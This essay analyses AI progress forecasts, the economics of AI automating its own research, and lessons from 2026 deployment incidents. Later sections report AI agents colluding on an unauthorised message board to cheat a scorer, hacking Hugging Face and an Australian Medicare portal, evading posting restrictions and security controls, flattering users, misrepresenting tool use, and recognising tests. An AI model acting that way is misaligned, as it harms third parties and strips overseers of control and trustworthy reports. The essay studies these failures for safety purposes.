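The bet was also a better test of how fast AI would progress than of how smoothly. A year before the gold medals, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, which earned silver and was one point short of gold, though people had to translate the problems into a formal language for them and some solutions took days. Christiano's theory predicts that AI would reach silver before gold, but he wrongly expected the whole process to take longer. People who believe in continuous progress can still be badly wrong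 about dates, and a developer that planned its safety work around forecast dates would have been unprepared.

### Predicting a particular danger

A company that knows how it will train its next model can probably forecast the model's loss, and perhaps its rough position on a broad index. To forecast a specific danger, it also needs to know how the general measure relates to the dangerous task, and small errors then matter a great deal. For example, an excellent forecast might be that the model will get each step of a 50-step cyberattack right with a probability of 0.95, give or take 0.03. But at 0.92 the model would complete the attack 1.5% of the time, and at 0.98 it would do so 36% of the time.

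Particular skills can also improve much faster than general ones. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% less than three months later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports these figures, which come from the company, along with a much smaller rise on a coding test, from 56.3% to 69.9%. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 improved even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. Mantell and Stewart give a similar example from *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy game. The best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of their games at the basic difficulty six months later. Neither skill is dangerous in itself, but a company extrapolating from its general trend would have had little reason to expect gains that large.

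Forecasts should work best for dangers, such as some kinds of cyberattack, that researchers have already broken into stages and measured in several earlier models. A developer can see each new model get further through the attack and assume that a later one will soon complete it, even if the developer can't predict exactly when. The scoring argument strengthens this advantage of gradual progress.

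A forecast helps much less with a danger that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects powerful new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. A company can use such a forecast to decide when to test more, but not what to test for. He also expects models at that level to be better at recognising when they are being tested. If he is right, tests for new dangers will become less trustworthy as the loss falls and the need for testing grows.

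## Would AI that does AI research turn the ramp into a jump?

People did most of the research behind the trends in benchmark scores and text prediction. Those trends may be a poor guide to progress once AI does the research, because each better system would also be better at research. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Economists have since found that a jump might not follow even if AI did all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Better software supplies more automated researchers, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the supply of researchers grows fast enough to offset this.

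### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning algorithms, data, training methods and everything else apart from hardware. Doubling *A* halves the computing power needed for a given result. In a standard model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995,

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 52%. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29%.

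While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then *r* is 1.2, and each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by about 1.07. If λ is 0.4 instead, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.93. The table shows both cases for software whose initial growth rate is one doubling a year.

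| Year | λ = 0.6: doublings so far | λ = 0.6: current doubling time | λ = 0.4: doublings so far | λ = 0.4: current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 months | 0 | 12 months |
| 5 | 6.1 | 8 months | 4.3 | 16 months |
| 10 | 17 | 4 months | 7.6 | 20 months |
| 14 | 51 | 11 days | 9.8 | 24 months |

When λ is 0.6, the doubling time shrinks by about 25 days every year. It reaches zero after a little over 14 years, when the idealised curve becomes infinite. When λ is 0.4, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly, even though AI still does all the research.

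Even the accelerating curve is continuous, so it passes through every level in turn. A forecaster who knew λ and β could predict all of it. Someone who expected one doubling a year would be off by seven doublings after ten years, but would have had most of that time to notice the error. The curve looks like a jump only near the end, when a great deal happens in a few weeks.

*r* shows whether growth accelerates, but not how soon. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, *r* is still 1.2, but the curve takes about 29 initial doubling times, instead of 14, to become infinite. The timing also depends on how long the initial doubling time is. If automating research first shortened it from a year to a month, the 14 doubling times would take 14 months instead of 14 years.

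### Limits on the curve

Nobody seriously expects software to become infinitely good. If it can double only 20 more times before reaching a limit, then in the accelerating case it would get there in a little under 11 years, when the doubling time was still three months. Software would have improved a millionfold, but the curve would never reach its nearly vertical part.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out another limit, which he calls the generation time. This is the time from when an AI starts work to when the successor it develops starts work. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the four generations in one year improve on their predecessors by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Software would become 1,024 times better that year, which is enormous but finite. The curve can become vertical only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

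Ord also shows that the usual equations leave out some kinds of growth. For example, the growth rate could itself grow exponentially, so that progress beats any ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite. He concludes that a true singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. But these models usually measure only how efficiently AI runs. Ord points out that AI could also research ways to become more intelligent, so the models may underestimate how fast it would improve.

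Whether the curve ever becomes vertical matters less for safety than for mathematics, because a developer whose software improved a thousandfold in a year would have very little time to study each system either way.

### Less time to learn

If a developer on the accelerating curve released a new model every six months, each model's software would at first be about half a doubling better than the last. After ten years, each release would bring an improvement of 1.7 doublings, and after thirteen years about six, which would make the software about 75 times better. The developer would have passed through all the intermediate levels, but people outside it would never have used a system at most of them. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI.

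Safety researchers would also have less time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* argues that alignment work on such systems is probably particularly valuable.

Automating AI research could also make it harder to learn about risks from deployment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that as people do less of the research, they may lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find problems. A misaligned AI that helps build its successors might even sabotage their development or leave faults in place, which would make iterative deployment much less reliable.

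### Davidson's and Forethought's models

Davidson's 2023 model ranks AI systems by the computing power needed to train them, adjusted for better software. He estimated that training an AI able to do all human jobs would take between ten and a billion times as much computing power as training one able to do 20% of them, most likely about 10,000 times as much. In the model, investors close part of this gap by paying for larger training runs, and AI closes another part by improving software and chips.

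Astral Codex Ten reproduces one of Davidson's rough calculations. If 20,000 good researchers take two years to double the quality of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If it takes a hundred times as much work by the time AGI arrives, that is four million researcher-years. A tenth of the computers that trained the AGI could run 100 million copies of it, because training takes far more computing power than running. Those copies would complete the next doubling in about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

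His median forecast was that AI would be doing much of its own research around 2040 and reach human level in 2043. Part of that timetable looks too slow. He guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI around 2034, but Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are already spending a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

Astral Codex Ten varied the model's assumptions and found that most changes moved the dates but still produced an explosion. Either of two assumptions could prevent it: that adding more researchers in parallel hardly helps, or that tasks AI can't do hold up nearly everything else. The blog argued that to do so, either would need values that don't match the ordinary economy, but acknowledged that 100 million AI researchers would be unusual enough to make such comparisons unreliable.

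Davidson returned to the question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), which he wrote with Thomas Houlden for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper simulates what happens after AI fully automates AI research. It keeps the number of chips constant and assumes that AI's research labour grows in proportion to its software, as in the worked cases above.

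Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after automation, which requires *r* to be above 1. They also assumed that automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress would.

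One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The worry seems fair, because the simulation's results depend on the authors' beliefs about a few uncertain quantities. Someone with different beliefs could run it and get a much smaller explosion.

Direct estimates of *r* would be better evidence. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

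These values are surprisingly high. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate of about 0.32 for productivity in the whole US economy. The difference may be real, because software has no factories to rebuild and many improvements are quick to test. But software researchers have also had more computing power nearly every year. If some of the progress credited to their ideas came from the extra computing power, an estimate based on that history would overstate what AI researchers could do with a fixed amount of it.

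### What could hold up the loop

The biggest doubt is whether AI researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its public models. A company can run more AI researchers as its software improves, but they might spend much of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas.

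Suppose a 1% increase in research labour raises research effort by only *s*%, because research also depends on experiments and the computing power for them is fixed. Progress then accelerates only if *s* × λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, *s* has to be more than five-sixths. If *s* is a half, the growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling instead of rising by 7%.

Better software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. That would help less if they also had to run larger experiments to learn anything about the latest models. Chan and colleagues say the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they need to. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and AI might get better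 at this.

Some algorithmic improvements may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would not raise capability at all until developers had enough computing power to use them. But developers may have found so many improvements for large models only because they kept building larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that don't depend on larger models.

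Training time is another constraint. A large training run can take three months or more, and even a clever AI can't get the result by reasoning alone. Developers could get around this to some extent by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

A few tasks that AI can't do may also hold back the rest. Davidson's model represents this with a parameter he set using comparable parts of the economy. If AI labour and everything else start out equally important, his setting implies that a hundred times as much AI labour multiplies output by about 3.3, and an unlimited amount multiplies it by only 4. Demirer and colleagues' GitHub study implied a much tighter bottleneck, in which an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. If AI research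 is more like shipping software than Davidson assumed, the loop will be much weaker until AI can do the remaining tasks too.

Bottlenecks could turn an explosion into what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts what one step needs by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by almost half. After that, even a millionfold improvement in the same step would hardly reduce the total. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other step. A spurt could still be dangerous if a model gained an important ability during it.

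AI might also get much better at AI research, where a computer can often check the results, without getting much better at other things. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow skills than in all skills at once. That would limit the economic effects, but it wouldn't rule out rapid progress in hacking.

Money could ease some of these bottlenecks. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if AI can replace workers throughout the economy, growth can become explosive even with *r* as low as 0.32, because investment can then add workers as well as machines. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. This loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to build chip factories and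 power stations.

### How much research AI does now

By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level. That share rose from about 1% or less early in the year to 26% in August.

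Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. A steady bias in Claude's favour couldn't by itself explain such a large rise, but outsiders have no independent count to compare it with. The 26% figure is also a poor measure of speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster. Most of the speedup would come from automating the last few tasks, because research would be ten times as fast when AI's share reached 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%.

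Other figures point in the same direction but are also hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the GitHub study found that extra code doesn't produce a proportional increase in finished software. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows the company thinks AI coders are worth the computing power, but it doesn't measure what they produce.

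The evidence about research judgement is mixed. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on AI research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. The results in Naam's data on real work at OpenAI and in METR's test of AI-designed evaluations are also less impressive than the benchmark results.

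### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this by measuring AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that the efficiency of training methods and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year recently. Tripling effort has therefore roughly tripled efficiency, which means *r* is about 1.

They estimate from the past relationship between computing power and scores that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For AI to sustain the pace without more people or chips, those seven points alone have to triple research effort. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%, and anything more would make progress accelerate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

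They then compare this with what Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

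The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Helping engineers with their tasks also raises total research effort less than it raises their productivity, because research needs chips as well as labour.

But recent points may have added more than the average. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have been worth 19%. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Putting that into their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. If research effort is also growing faster than they assumed, as OpenAI's spending on AI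 coders suggests, the threshold goes back up.

AI most likely wasn't driving its own acceleration by mid-2026, because even the most generous figure for its usefulness falls short of the threshold on Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate. They call the calculation very rough and expect the gain per point to keep rising. Chan and colleagues also think AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably getting close.

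Progress can speed up before then for other reasons. METR found faster progress inside Anthropic, but this doesn't show that the loop had closed, because the company was also adding people and chips. Pachocki credits automation with only a small part of OpenAI's faster progress in 2026, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

### Forecasts

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance that AI research would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He said he had come to this view reluctantly. Chan and colleagues, including Clark, Pachocki and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, say tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be automating research projects of several months by mid-2028.

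These forecasts are about automation, which might not speed up progress. AI does all the research in both of the worked cases, but progress slows down in one of them. A 2025 survey by METR asked more directly about acceleration. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the combined growth of computing power and software efficiency would be three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Those answers came before most of the evidence from 2026. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, had become more confident and published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

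In his November essay for OpenAI, Pachocki said an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. He based this on the sudden run of mathematical results at OpenAI. Deep learning researchers have also long overlooked simple insights, so a better model might find many of them in quick succession.

The comparison is suggestive, but a proof only has to be checked, while a new training method usually has to be tested in experiments on expensive computers. Pachocki acknowledges that his field relies more on experimentation. Progress might also speed up only temporarily, until the overlooked insights run out. Even so, a temporary speedup in pretraining would matter more than most, because it could bring unforeseen abilities. Pachocki doubts that research on alignment and monitoring could keep up with the fastest pace this would allow.

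### Which measurement would show the loop closing

The best sign would be AI software improvement speeding up by more than extra people and chips can explain. A company could track how much computing power it needs each year to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, roughly 2.5-fold a year. If that rate rose with each new generation of AI systems doing research, while staff and research computing stayed the same, the loop would be sustaining its own acceleration.

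Leading companies are unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips just to take a measurement, so Cunningham and colleagues want to estimate the strength of each part of the loop, multiply the estimates and track the result over time. They know least about how much research effort increases when a model gets slightly better. A company could measure this by randomly giving some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then comparing what they achieve. It would also need to publish how it divides its research budget among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. There are no public figures for the last of these.

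Outsiders would depend on the companies for most of this information, because developers use their best models internally first. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends collecting better indicators but warns that they may not settle the argument. Someone who expects a bottleneck at 95% automation can accept every sign of progress up to 94% without changing their mind.

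The acceleration would also be hard to detect at first. In the accelerating case above, the doubling time falls only from 12 months to a little over 10 in the first two years. Published estimates of how fast AI training methods are improving range from about threefold to tenfold a year, so researchers could easily miss a change of that size. The acceleration would be much easier to see by year ten, when software would be doubling every four months.

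## What deployment has taught, and what it missed

By late 2026, enough real failures had occurred to test the arguments about iterative deployment. Many of the best-documented ones happened at OpenAI, which has published long accounts of them. Only one of the failures described here began with a public release. The others happened while OpenAI was training, testing or using its models internally.

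### Flattery in GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. Some of the staff said the new version "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were already studying related problems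 such as emotional reliance.

The small trial couldn't have settled the matter, because people often enjoy flattery and rate it highly. The same problem had affected the model's training. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of deployed models, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The failure, which the wider deployment revealed, closely fits Wentworth's argument that training on people's ratings rewards answers that merely look good.

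OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user ratings were good. It also said it had realised how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It could only have learned that by watching people use the product, but it could have done so without a faulty update.

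Tests before release could probably have caught the flattery, since a few experts noticed something after talking to the model. The full harm is harder to judge. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and says this had been going on for some time before the April update made it much worse. Restoring the previous version therefore reversed the increase but left the older problem. A weekend of monitoring also wouldn't reveal harm that builds up over months of conversation.

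### Replaying old conversations

A year later, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) described Deployment Simulation, a way to look for some of these problems before release. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, using only those from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and removes identifying details. It then deletes the model's last answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. Other AI models search the new answers for bad behaviour and count how often each kind occurs. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations to check the simulation's predictions.

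Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that ordinary tests cover too few situations, don't represent normal use, and are easy for models to recognise as tests. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as writing forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. They finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results.

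Their best-known result is that the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%. Those cases covered only forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in 7 of the same 13 cases. When Williams and colleagues included misaligned behaviour as well, the simulation's accuracy was 84%. Thirteen cases is also a very small sample, and a method that was right only three-quarters of the time would get at least 12 of them right about one time in eight.

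The forecasts of how often each behaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. If something happened 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much worse. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the real rate was 35.2.

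Calculator hacking was also the method's main success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. A developer can therefore discover a new behaviour this way and still badly misjudge how common it will be. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

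The simulation was also compared with a very simple forecast that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. Its advantage was clearer among behaviours whose rates changed a lot, where it was more accurate on 8 of 11. Those cases matter most, but a developer doesn't know in advance which they will be.

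OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million, so developers still need other tests for the rarest failures.

The method also usually simulates only one answer, so it can't show how a model's flattery affects someone over many weeks, or what an agent will try after hours of failure. And old conversations can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models didn't have.

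OpenAI has started to adapt the method for agents that write code. It used about 120,000 work sessions by its own staff, with another AI model simulating the files and tools so that the unreleased agent couldn't damage anything real. A third model, used to distinguish the simulated work from the real work, was wrong 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. This is a promising way to assess a model before staff use it, though it replays only the last part of each session.

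Outsiders can do a rougher version of this. With a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to be useful for checking a company's claims, at least for chatbots.

Deployment Simulation weakens the argument for learning through wide release, because a company can now find some common failures before it releases a model. But the method depends on conversations from earlier releases. It is perhaps the clearest example of a developer using lessons from one system to improve the next, as supporters of iterative deployment hoped.

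### A model that kept trying

In 2026, OpenAI paused a model and later restored it to internal use. The company had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped. Replaying single answers would probably have missed this failure.

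In one test, OpenAI's model found a better way to train a small language model. Staff had told it to report its results only in the company's internal chat, but the public competition it was working on asked people to post their results online. The model followed the competition's instructions and got past the restrictions that should have stopped it from posting. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several competitors had already seen it and used the idea in their own record-breaking entries. The harm was trivial, but OpenAI couldn't take the idea back, even though it had never released the model.

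In another case, each of the model's steps looked acceptable, but together they evaded a security control. OpenAI's existing safeguards mostly judged one action at a time. The company wrote new tests based on what had happened, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

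This is good evidence for learning from small-scale use. Staff noticed the failures while few people had access, and OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards before restoring access. Longer tests might have found the same problems earlier, since OpenAI says its existing tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. The evidence that the changes worked is weaker, because OpenAI gave no figures and tested the new monitor on kinds of failure it already knew about.

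OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. On the same day, its investigators discovered that other OpenAI agents had attacked another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data. They did this during a cybersecurity test in which they had to find and exploit software flaws. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so the incident involved no decision about a public release.

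OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did instead. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack.

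The agents had found a way to work out the answers within hours. But some had read about the test online and reasoned that its automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn enough about the scorer to fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the version OpenAI was using didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

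Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. OpenAI says neither its customers' data nor its products were affected.

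OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed such messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, but the people in charge didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

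Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security alert came three days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

A pre-release test revealed this failure, but the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI had run it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make the model over a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems during this test. The damage wouldn't necessarily have been a hundred times smaller, because one agent's discovery could help all the others.

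OpenAI also had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour.

OpenAI learned from the investigation that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now trains models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

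Outsiders can't easily tell whether this will be enough. OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, so the investigators didn't assess the company's safeguards, the earlier warnings or the planned remedies. METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix those causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then, the developer may already be training the next model.

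Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during tests before release.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agents in the Hugging Face attack to hack something, so the nature of the test could explain what they did. The Australian case is harder to explain that way. On 18 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

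Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but the agent did read parts of internal program files and create a small test file on the server.

*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays OpenAI's account that it found the access while reviewing past training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered billions of runs. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and the company told the Australian government 29 days later by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI later said it should have shared its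 early findings sooner.

The delay made the lesson much less useful. The agent had broken into the portal more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed at once, it would have known that an agent doing ordinary research could break into other people's computers, and it might have taken the warnings in late June and early July more seriously. Australia's systems didn't detect the intrusion either, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why.

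OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy within three days, its own part in the Hugging Face attack after nine days, and the Medicare access after up to eight weeks. This is probably partly because millions of people could see ChatGPT's flattery, while only OpenAI could see what its internal agents were doing. Wide release is a good way to find failures that users notice, but it offers much less protection against an agent that does something forbidden while completing its task, because the user may see only the finished work.

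### Tests that models recognise

Developers can learn from tests and monitoring only if the behaviour they see is representative. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is making this harder to ensure. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test can look much safer than it is.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it thinks are real and 0.1% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 99% of a developer's tests, the developer will measure a rate of about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the true rate. If the model recognises only 5% of the tests, the measured rate will be about 0.96%, close to the true rate.

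Williams and colleagues measured how easy different tests are to recognise. They gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each one came from a test or real use. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about how someone would judge it.

| Source of the conversation or task | Separate copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
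|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |

"Scheming" here means secretly working against what people want. The copy recognised nearly every traditional test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It was no more likely to label simulated conversations as tests than real conversations. The simulation therefore looks realistic, and most of the conversations behind the 5.1% figure were probably ordinary ones that happened to resemble tests, such as students asking for homework help.

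This is encouraging for common problems in chatbots, but it helps less with tests for scheming, which are among the most important for safety. Developers have to put a model in an unusual situation to find out whether it would betray them, and such situations are rare in old conversations.

Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test and tried very hard to pass it. A developer therefore can't assume that such awareness always makes test results too optimistic.

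### When reasoning becomes harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called such monitoring a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it would miss some misbehaviour.

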